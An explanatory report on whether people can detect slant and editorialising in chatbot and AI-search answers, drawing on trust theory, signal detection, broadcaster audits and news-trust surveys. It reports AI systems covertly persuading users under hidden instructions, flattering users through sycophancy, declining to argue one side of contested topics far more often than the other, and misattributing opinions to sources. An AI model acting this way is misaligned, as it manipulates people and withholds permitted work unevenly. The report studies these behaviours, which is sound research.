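# Trust in AI systems as information intermediaries: how users detect editorialising and what erodes confidence

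## What trust, reliance and editorialising mean, and what theory predicts

An information intermediary stands between people and the sources they would otherwise have to read themselves. Newspapers, librarians and encyclopaedias have long done this work. Early search engines did less of it, since they ranked pages and left the reading to the user. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write a reply instead, and search engines now show AI summaries above many of their results. In this report, an *AI answer* is any text that a chatbot or search engine writes in reply to a question.

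*Editorialising* is adding a judgement, or a slant in selection, wording or emphasis, to something presented as a report. An AI system can do this when it chooses what to include in an answer. Human editors do it too, but newspaper readers have had a long time to learn where to expect it, such as in opinion pages, columns and papers with a known party line. AI answers carry few such markers. Researchers therefore want to know whether people can tell when an answer is slanted, how their trust changes when they think it is, and whether they rely on good answers more than bad ones. Their results conflict a good deal, partly because studies often use the same word for quite different measurements.

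### How a slant gets into an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some AI answers come from the model alone. For many others, the system first turns the question into a search, retrieves documents and selects passages, from which the model writes a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that a well-designed system of this kind can ground its replies in verified material, which reduces hallucinations (plausible statements that the sources do not support). Grounding does much less to prevent slant, because a reply can be faithful to every document behind it and still favour one side.

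Take an invented case. Someone asks whether the congestion charge in the town of Port Ellery has worked. The system retrieves traffic counts, air measurements, an auditor's report and a survey of shops. One possible answer runs:

> In the first year, car trips into the centre fell by 14%. Nitrogen dioxide fell by 6%, about as much as in a nearby town with no charge. The auditor found that the scheme cost more to run than it raised. In a traders' survey, 41% of shops reported lower sales. Whether the charge has worked depends on which of these results matters most.

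Another runs:

> Yes, the charge has worked. Car trips into the centre have plunged by 14% in a single year, and the air is cleaner, with nitrogen dioxide down 6%. Some shopkeepers have complained about sales.

Both figures in the shorter answer are correct, but the answer is slanted in five ways. It drops the auditor's report (selection). It puts the good news first and the shops last, where a hurried reader may not reach them (order). It says traffic "plunged", and it turns the 41% of shops that "reported" lower sales into "some shopkeepers" who "complained" (wording). It leaves out the nearby town, and without it the charge seems to have caused the 6% (omission). It also opens with a judgement on the question (explicit verdict). Order and wording are the usual tools of *framing*, which means presenting the same facts so that some aspects or values stand out.

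Readers can spot a verdict or a loaded verb in the answer itself, but they have to check the documents to notice that the auditor is missing. People use AI answers largely to avoid that checking. The longer answer is also open to dispute, since an opponent of the charge might object that it puts the traffic figure first. The five places don't matter equally. In the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot that only placed sponsored products first hardly changed what people chose, but one instructed to persuade changed their choices a great deal.

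Editorialising does not have to be intentional. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. *Covert steering*, where a company or campaign instructs a system to favour a view or product without telling the user, fits that definition. But a slant may also come from the training text, the pages the search returned, or the user. Someone who asks why the charge has failed may get an account of its failure because of *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users. Editorialising without a persuader is a problem for one of the theories below.

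### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's belief or feeling that a source is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. *Reliance* is what the person does with an answer, such as accepting it or changing a decision because of it. *Trustworthiness* is how far the source deserves trust, whatever people think of it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from two older papers that define trust slightly differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Lee and See (2004), who reviewed research on how people use automated systems in *Trust in Automation*, define it as "the attitude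 that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual vulnerable. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Willingness is an intention, so it comes one step after attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions by proposing that people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. On this account, someone whose attitude to a chatbot stays the same may accept its answer about film trivia but not about the dose of a medicine.

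Trust and reliance can also occur separately. Mayer and colleagues observe that an employee may cooperate with a coworker she does not trust because she knows that a manager would punish any betrayal. Lee and See describe the reverse case, in which operators trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. A person may distrust the AI summary at the top of a results page and still read nothing else.

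Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed studies of chatbots and similar advisers, put two more steps before reliance. The first is scepticism, which means recognising that a response may be wrong or need checking, and the second is verification, the checking itself. People can rely on an answer despite being sceptical of it, or reject one without having found anything wrong with it. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance and few measured scepticism, so researchers have often inferred what people noticed from their behaviour.

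A warning about bias can reduce a chatbot's influence more than it reduces people's reported trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that the chatbot leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest warning cut the change in their opinions by 28%, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary within a sample). Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations. Part of this gap may arise because the trust question was about AI chatbots in general. Still, a researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed most of the warning's effect.

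### Perceived slant, measured slant and the problem of false alarms

*Perceived slant* is the side that readers say an answer favours. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured it for ChatGPT as a whole, on a five-point scale from a strong left-wing bias to a strong right-wing bias, with "relatively neutral" in the middle. *Measured slant* is judged against a standard that doesn't depend on the reader. Trained coders might count the arguments for each side, or an experimenter might write an answer with a known slant. People can dispute any such standard, as the opponent of the Port Ellery charge would, but without one nobody can tell whether a reader who reports a bias is right.

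Suppose that 60% of readers call a set of slanted answers biased. That sounds like vigilance, but the figure would be just the same if those readers called 60% of everything biased. The *noticing rate*, the share of people who say that an answer was biased when it was, therefore means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share who say so when it was not. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, combines the two into a measure of how well people tell the cases apart:

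d′ = z(noticing rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, about 84% gives 1 and about 16% gives −1. Someone who flags slanted and neutral answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however suspicious that person may be. Here are two invented groups of readers:

| | Group A | Group B |
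|---|---|---|
| Flags slanted answers (noticing rate) | 60% | 40% |
| Flags neutral answers (false alarm rate) | 50% | 10% |
| z(noticing rate) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| z(false alarm rate) | 0 | −1.28 |
| d′ | 0.25 | 1.03 |

If two groups of users each judge 100 slanted and 100 neutral answers, the group that catches more of the slanted ones can still be much worse at detecting slant. Say Group A flags 110 answers as slanted and is right about 60, while Group B flags 50 and is right about 40. Group A is more suspicious, but it is close to guessing because it flags 50 of the neutral answers as well as 60 of the slanted ones. Group B flags only 10 neutral answers. Both groups' flags are less often right when slanted answers are rare. With one slanted answer in ten, about 12% of Group A's flags are right and about 31% of Group B's.

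The same two rates also give a measure of suspicion, which psychologists call response bias or the criterion: −½ × [z(noticing rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is −0.13 for Group A and 0.77 for Group B, and a lower value means people are readier to flag. A warning that makes people doubt everything will raise the noticing rate, so it may look like a successful remedy even though d′ has not changed.

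The formula assumes that people's impressions of slanted and of neutral answers form two bell curves of equal width, and it breaks down at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which researchers have to adjust slightly. More important, an experiment must include neutral answers as well as slanted ones. One study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues did the equivalent for factual errors, using a chatbot that mixed hallucinated quiz answers with correct ones. Researchers must also ask participants about bias. Blanchard and colleagues point to evidence that people in cooperative communication seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something triggers them to do so. A question about bias is such a trigger, so noticing rates are probably higher in experiments than in everyday use.

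### Persuasion knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, set out to explain how people cope with advertisers and salespeople. People learn about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and they use that knowledge when somebody tries again. Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, list the kinds of knowledge a person brings as knowledge of the topic, of persuasion, and of the agent doing the persuading. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes recognising a tactic as a change of meaning that may lead the person to resist. For example, a puppy in an advertisement means something different once the viewer understands why it is there. But the same knowledge can make people more open if they conclude that the other party is trying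 to help them, as Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) explain in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*.

The model predicts that people will show little resistance to AI answers when nothing suggests an intent to persuade, but a good deal when something does. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a close test of this prediction. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support a policy, using facts and evidence, and to hide that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the text as AI-generated, and 6.3 among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions. The last group also scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of awareness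 that someone had tried to persuade them.

The pattern fits the theory well, although the awareness measure was exploratory and the design cannot show that awareness caused the resistance. The group without any notice is more informative about detection, because those people could see the whole conversation and still moved twice as far as the people who had read the instructions. The informed group did not have to detect anything, because the instructions were on a card on the screen, yet they still showed half the effect.

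Omission is a harder case. Under the economic theory of "unravelling", a rational buyer should assume the worst when a seller withholds a measure of quality. The buyer first assumes that the product is average, then reasons that a seller with a better-than-average product would have disclosed the measure. The buyer therefore lowers the estimate to the average of the bottom half, and repeats the reasoning until only the worst quality is left. Most evidence suggests that people do not reason this way unprompted. For example, films that studios withhold from critics earn more than similar films that critics have reviewed. But Gurney and colleagues found that people who learned in a conversation, with a restaurant host or the Google Assistant, that a restaurant's hygiene grade was unavailable thought less of the restaurant, and remembered the missing grade more often, than people who saw in an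 ordinary listing that it was unavailable.

This seems only partly encouraging for chatbots. A diner who asks for the grade and doesn't get it knows that a grade exists, but a reader of the shorter Port Ellery answer doesn't know there is a nearby town to compare with. Readers can apply persuasion knowledge only to what they notice, and a well-made omission gives them nothing to notice. The model also requires a persuader with a goal. If an answer is slanted because the chatbot's training text was slanted, a reader who looks for a motive may find none and wrongly conclude that the answer is neutral.

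### The hostile media effect

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) explains why people see a slant that others do not, whereas persuasion knowledge may explain why they miss one. In 1982 militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon, and American television reported at length on how far Israel was responsible. Vallone and colleagues showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The students rated the programmes on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave them 2.9, the pro-Arab students 6.7 and the neutral students 3.8.

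Two mechanisms seem to explain the gap in perceived bias between pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students. First, people who believe that the truth lies almost wholly on one side will find a balanced account unfair, even if they agree with everyone else about what was in it. Second, the two groups perceived the content differently. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. When the researchers held these differences constant, the gap in perceived bias shrank but remained significant, so each mechanism contributes. In both groups, students who rated themselves better informed saw more bias against their own side.

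The effect has limits that later users of the idea sometimes forget. In a telephone survey of 160 voters before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers found that 66% thought the media generally fair, though 89% of those who did see a bias thought it ran against their own candidate. Strong feeling seems to be necessary, since follow-up studies after the election, with readers who had mostly stopped caring, found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Vallone and colleagues also acknowledged that they had "no measure of objective truth or fairness", only a comparison with neutral students, who might have had leanings of their own. They could therefore show that perceived slant depends on the perceiver, but not compute a false alarm rate.

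Applied to AI answers, the theory predicts many false alarms when balanced answers cover contested topics, with each side reporting a slant against itself, and few when the topic is one that nobody cares about. It also implies, though the 1985 study did not test this, that readers should miss a slant towards their own side because the answer looks to them like the plain truth. Existing opinions about chatbots are hard to interpret. Among the people who saw no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They may have been showing hostile perception, repeating politicians' complaints about "woke" AI, or observing a real bias, since several studies that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite have found a left-wing slant in the output of language models. Separating these explanations requires a measure of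 slant that does not depend on the reader.

### The machine heuristic

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008 that when people are not thinking hard, they assume that a machine has no opinions or interests, so whatever it selects or writes must be objective. He called this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. It predicts that readers will find the same text less slanted and more credible if they believe a machine produced it.

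The shortcut should lower both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate. Readers would report slant less often when there is none, but would also miss more real slants, and their sensitivity (d′) need not change. For a partisan reading about a contested topic, the hostile media effect works in the opposite direction, and neither theory specifies which effect should be stronger.

The label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is not a good test of this, because between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Any shortcut triggered by that knowledge could already have affected every group. A proper test needs readers who differ in what they believe about the author. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment of this kind by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations persuaded people about equally whether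 they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. This counts against the idea that machines persuade better because they seem impartial, but it does not settle whether they seem impartial. Any impression of impartiality may not last, because most of the unwarned people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong view yet of the political bias of chatbots, and American politicians of both parties are promoting such views.

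### Trust in automation

Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Producing an AI answer involves at least selecting data and transforming information, so their theory applies with little adjustment. They start with two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Researchers who study AI answers call these errors *overreliance*, accepting an answer that is wrong, and *underreliance*, rejecting one that is right. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both errors.

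Whether people rely on a system appropriately depends partly on how well their trust fits it. Lee and See distinguish three aspects of this fit. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the whole system. If a user trusts a chatbot equally on train times and tax policy, that trust has low specificity, and it may be well calibrated for train times but badly calibrated for tax policy.

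People can trust a system to the right degree only if they receive information about how well it performs, how it works and what its designers meant it for. Someone given a wrong train time finds out at the station, but someone who reads a slanted account of a tax reform gets no such correction and may believe it for years. The theory therefore implies that trust in AI answers should drop after errors that people can see, but hardly respond to slant unless somebody else exposes it. This is worrying because a source could gain trust by being accurate on everything people can check, and then be believed when it slants what nobody checks.

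How an exposure affects trust may depend on what the reader thinks has failed. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability (competence in a particular domain), benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person finds acceptable). A wrong date counts against ability, while a hidden slant counts against benevolence or integrity, which getting more dates right does not repair. Consistency does not help much either. In Mayer and colleagues' example, employees can predict that their boss will punish whoever brings bad news, so they do not risk bringing any. Similarly, a reader who knows that a chatbot always leans left can correct for the slant without trusting the chatbot.

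Benevolence and integrity are awkward to apply to software, however. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to parties the truster sees as acting with volition. People may or may not see a chatbot that way, but they certainly see the organisation behind it that way. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the instructions given to a campaign's chatbot, participants rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

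## Audits of how often AI answers mix opinion with reporting

Whether people can detect editorialising depends partly on how much of it there is. Researchers estimate the amount with audits, asking several AI systems a set of questions and checking the answers against a written standard.

### The European broadcasters' audit

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the work and published it that October as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from the participating organisations rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them. On each criterion they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An issue was significant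 if it had a material effect, such as an error that could seriously mislead a reader.

Two of the criteria deal with opinion. One is whether an answer makes clear what is fact and what is somebody's view. Copilot failed this criterion when it told Czech Radio, as a fact, that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history", which a politician had said in an interview. The other, which the EBU calls editorialisation, covers judgements the assistant adds itself, in words the cited source doesn't contain. The journalists applied it only to answers that used or claimed to use their own organisation's content, because they wanted to know which opinions readers might wrongly attribute to them.

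These are the shares of answers with significant issues, worked out from the EBU's counts:

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorialising | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Too little context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Factual errors, quotations aside | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Wrong quotations (answers with quotations only) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
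| Poor or missing sources | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Any of these | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |

The 45% figure therefore mostly reflects problems with sources and facts. Serious editorialising was much rarer, but when milder cases are included, 20% of answers editorialised and 24% blurred fact and opinion. Gemini made the fewest serious factual errors but editorialised the most, so a system's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much it editorialises.

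One of the answers marked down came from Gemini, after the German broadcaster ARD asked it whether climate change can be stopped. Gemini replied that it was "crucial" to limit the rise in temperatures and that "a drastic and rapid reduction of these emissions to zero is necessary". It credited these views to *Tagesschau*, ARD's news programme, without linking to any report. Many climate scientists would agree with both statements, but ARD objected that they are views about what people ought to do, and that Gemini had attributed them to a broadcaster with a duty to be impartial.

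Gemini's high score may be partly due to how the broadcasters phrased their questions. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often named the broadcaster without citing anything it had published. The journalists found incorrect or uncheckable claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. An assistant that often names the broadcaster has more chances to attribute an opinion to it. People who ask questions without that instruction may see fewer opinions attributed to broadcasters.

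The EBU also defines editorialising more narrowly than this report does. In the Port Ellery example, it would count "plunged" as editorialising if the source had said "fell", but it would assess the omission of the auditor's report under context, the criterion on which Copilot did worst. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this result to Copilot giving the shortest answers of the four assistants. If so, some of the slant from omission may be a by-product of brevity, which users tend to like. None of the EBU's criteria covered the order in which an answer presents its facts.

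If serious editorialising is this rare, even fairly discerning readers would be wrong most of the times they flagged it. If 6% of answers were slanted, about 7% of flags from the suspicious Group A in the earlier example would be correct, compared with about 20% from the more discerning Group B. If 20% of answers were slanted, those figures would rise to 23% and 50%.

The rates are less certain than they look in the table. They varied between organisations, from 1% to 17% of answers for opinion presented as fact and from 2% to 15% for editorialising. Each organisation rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a spread. Assistants may perform worse in some languages, and the EBU acknowledges that some journalists may have applied the scale more strictly than others, despite shared training materials and examples. Project teams checked that journalists had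 evidence for every significant issue they recorded, which would remove false alarms but would not find slant that a journalist had missed.

The figures are also old. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, and all four companies have since replaced their models. The BBC found serious confusion of fact and opinion in 12% of the answers it tested in a smaller audit in December 2024, and in 3% of those it tested in 2025. Editorialising also fell, even though the BBC used some paid versions in the earlier round and only free ones in the later. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 results to press for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

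### More caveats for one side than the other

An AI system can favour a side without stating an opinion if it hedges that side's case less than the other's. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11 language models. Each model wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages, with ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones for each combination of topic and language, making nearly 74,000 passages in all. A separate run of Gemini 3 Flash, one of the 11 models, then scored a sample of the passages for hedging, from 1 (a direct argument without caveats) to 5 (so many caveats that the position is hard to make out).

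The models hedged the "con" side more than the "pro" side in all 16 languages. The gap averaged 0.43 points, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 across languages, with English and German near the top. All 11 models showed the gap, but it was much larger in Cohere's Aya Expanse (0.88) than in Gemini 3 Flash (0.11). Models also declined to write the con side nearly three times as often as the pro side.

"Pro" meant supporting whatever position the researchers had named, which included defence operations, national identity and security measures as well as gender and environmental policies, so this result may not reflect a political leaning. Hardly anyone opposes some of the positions, such as medical services and school systems, and a human writer told to argue against medical services might also add caveats. The results for particular topics are harder to explain this way. The judge rated 85.5% of matched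 pairs of passages even-handed overall, but only between 60% and 75% on gender, immigration and climate change. In nearly all the lopsided pairs, the pro side got better treatment.

These scores depend on which model grades the pairs. On a common set, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11. However, they did not have people grade the pairs independently, and the models were asked to write articles, editorials and reports, not to answer questions. If models also add more caveats to one side when they answer questions, users will find it hard to notice, because they would have to ask for the cases both for and against a policy to compare the caveats.

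Amayuelas and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's arguments for and against a position, then used it to place that model's neutral passages between the two. Where the neutral passages fell varied by language, in a pattern that was largely the same across models. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. But 88% of all the variation was among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences in how they worded the requests. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's leaning. This also applies to single answers in the European audit, since each broadcaster generated one answer per question from each assistant, although the audit's totals across thousands of answers are more reliable.

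### Science summaries that claim too much

A summary can be slanted without favouring a party or a product, for example by making findings sound broader than the scientists did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit on who or what a finding applied to, restating a past-tense result as a general truth in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. If a trial reports that a drug reduced pain in most of its 200 patients, a summary saying that the drug reduces pain makes the first two changes.

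DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in between 26% and 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy didn't reduce overgeneralisation and seemed to increase it. Unlike most audits, the study included a human baseline. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest tested dated from early 2025, so the rates may no longer hold.

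An AI answer can editorialise by changing a paper's "reduced" to "reduces", which presents one study's finding as a general fact. Readers can detect the change only by checking the paper. It is especially hard to notice because the new sentence is shorter and reads better, contains no loaded words, and gives readers no political reason to object. Knowing how persuasion works doesn't help them much either, because nobody seems to be selling anything.

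### Whether the sources support the answer

Readers who are suspicious of an AI answer can check its sources. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify sources. It gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and their answers seldom indicated any uncertainty. The result became well known, but the task was unusual, because most people ask chatbots about events rather than asking where an excerpt came from.

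In a later study closer to ordinary use, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and found that the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports this finding and adds that only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated and that the rest lacked citations. This is a much better result than the Tow Center's, but the two studies measured different things, so comparing them does not show how much the systems have improved. The BBC's repeated audit allows a fairer comparison. In the first round, 25 answers had no direct link to a source, and in the second, only one answer lacked a direct link.

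Even links that work can mislead readers. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, in its comments for the EBU, described "ceremonial citations" that make an answer look well researched but do not support its claims. Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, including one about a 2012 mumps outbreak. Few users will check a quick question thoroughly, since journalists reported that doing so could take several hours for a single answer.

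### False stories from foreign states

NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran its own test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral (did this happen?) and one that assumed the story was true (why did this happen?). In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and NPR published the results in August.

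The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the story at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, but all six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. The AI summaries above search results did less well, though as a group they still debunked most of the stories they dealt with. Google's summaries debunked the story most of the time, DuckDuckGo's less often, and Bing's less than half the time. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers.

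NPR also found that chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while AI summaries did so more often. The test was lenient on ordinary search results, because a page passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

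The order of information in an answer matters. In one case, Meta AI repeated a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and credited it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer warned that no government had confirmed the number, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so a reader who stopped after the first few lines would have believed the story.

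Other tests in 2026 were less reassuring. Several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims, even after it had published articles about them. The press freedom group RSF found that chatbots pass on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This doesn't contradict NPR's finding that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. A chatbot can also cite a propaganda outlet to correct it.

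In the NPR test, Gemini wrote that the monastery claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign". The user had not asked for that verdict, and it might break a strict rule against editorialising, but NPR counted it as a success because the evidence supports it. An assistant that only set out what each government said would look more neutral but leave the reader worse informed. Counting verdicts is therefore not enough to measure editorialising, because someone also has to decide which verdicts the evidence supports.

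### Who judges the answers, and who is missing

In the European audit, the judges had an interest in the outcome. The EBU's members compete with AI companies for readers, and in its report the EBU calls for more control over how those companies use broadcasters' work and asks regulators to consider intervening. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names protected the comparison between ChatGPT and Gemini, but could not correct for a general readiness to find fault with AI. Mixing in articles by human journalists and scoring them by the same rules would have provided a useful control. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether 6% is more editorialising than a reader would find in a newspaper.

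An audit's results depend as much on its questions as on its judges. The EBU based its questions on real searches and did not try to trick the assistants, but its list includes "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which is hard to answer without giving a verdict. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 40% of the answers to that question and in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, so a different mix of questions would have changed the overall figure. The partners had to agree on the list well in advance, so it also contained few breaking stories. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by drawing 2,100 questions from BBC reports published the same day, but these were factual questions, which are better for testing accuracy than for detecting slant.

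Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the EBU's test. In everyday use, the assistants may have to rely on whichever outlets remain open to them. IPPR's *Revealed* found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC, and called such selection editorialising by AI companies. Some of it may instead result from publishers' decisions to block. Either way, readers get a narrower range of sources, which an audit that asks for a particular broadcaster's work will not detect.

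None of these audits showed ordinary readers the answers it had marked down, although the BBC separately surveyed the British public about trust in AI summaries, and other researchers have asked members of the public to rate answers for slant. The Dutch broadcaster NOS faulted ChatGPT for writing of "positive steps in the fight against climate change", because "positive" is a value judgement and readers might attribute it to NOS. An editor trained in impartiality will notice that word, but many readers would probably miss it, and some who noticed might think it fair.

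## Surveys of who trusts AI answers and why

For its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed people in nine countries about how they used AI and what they thought of it. The nine were Britain, France, three Nordic countries (Norway, Denmark and Finland), the United States, Argentina, Japan and Australia. Of the respondents, 57% had seen AI answers in their search results in the previous week. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% used a system such as ChatGPT every week, up from 34% in 2025.

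Most users trusted what they got, as the lead author, Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports. Of those who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. The figure was 76% for advice and 72% for news, and few people expressed distrust. But when the researchers asked why people used AI, 64% chose speed and ease and 56% chose being able to ask in ordinary language and follow up. Only 21% chose getting more reliable information than they could elsewhere. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose several reasons.)

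The institute's other large survey of 2026 had much less favourable results. YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the annual Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026). The report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), reports that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. In Britain, only 6% trust chatbots' answers, according to Press Gazette.

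A journalist could use these figures to report that people trust AI twice as much as the news or about half as much. The surveys don't contradict each other, but reconciling them takes some arithmetic.

### How 75% and 20% can both be right

Most of the difference between the 75% and the Digital News Report's 20% comes from who answered. The 75% is the share who trusted the replies among people who had used AI for factual questions. In the six countries with earlier data, 18% of respondents had done this in the past week, and 75% of 18% is about 14%, or roughly one person in seven. The 20% is a share of all respondents, including the large majority who never ask a chatbot for news.

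Those who do ask have selected themselves. In the Digital News Report, 44% of users trusted news from chatbots and 17% of non-users did, and 10% of people used chatbots for news each week. Applied to 1,000 people, those figures give:

| | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Do not | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

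The 197 people in the bottom row, who trust chatbots, are the 20% in the headline. Of these, 44 (22%) get news from chatbots, compared with 56 (7%) of the other 803, so people who trust chatbots are about three times as likely to do so. That could be because trust leads people to try chatbots, because good experiences build trust, or because disappointed users stop using them. A survey that questions each person once can't separate these explanations. The Reuters Institute also found that people use chatbots more in countries where trust in them is higher, but that pattern could have the same three causes.

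More than three-quarters of the people who trust chatbot news don't use it, so their opinion must be based on something else, such as what they have heard or how well a chatbot helped with a recipe or a spreadsheet. More than half of those who do use it don't say they trust it. Both groups show that trust and reliance can occur separately, as the theories predict.

Self-selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose a phone maker builds a news chatbot into its phones, and another 100 people in the table start using one without changing their minds about it. If 17 of them trust it, the same share as among other non-users, trust among users falls from 44% to about 31%. A newspaper might report a collapse of confidence, although all 1,000 people hold the same opinion as before.

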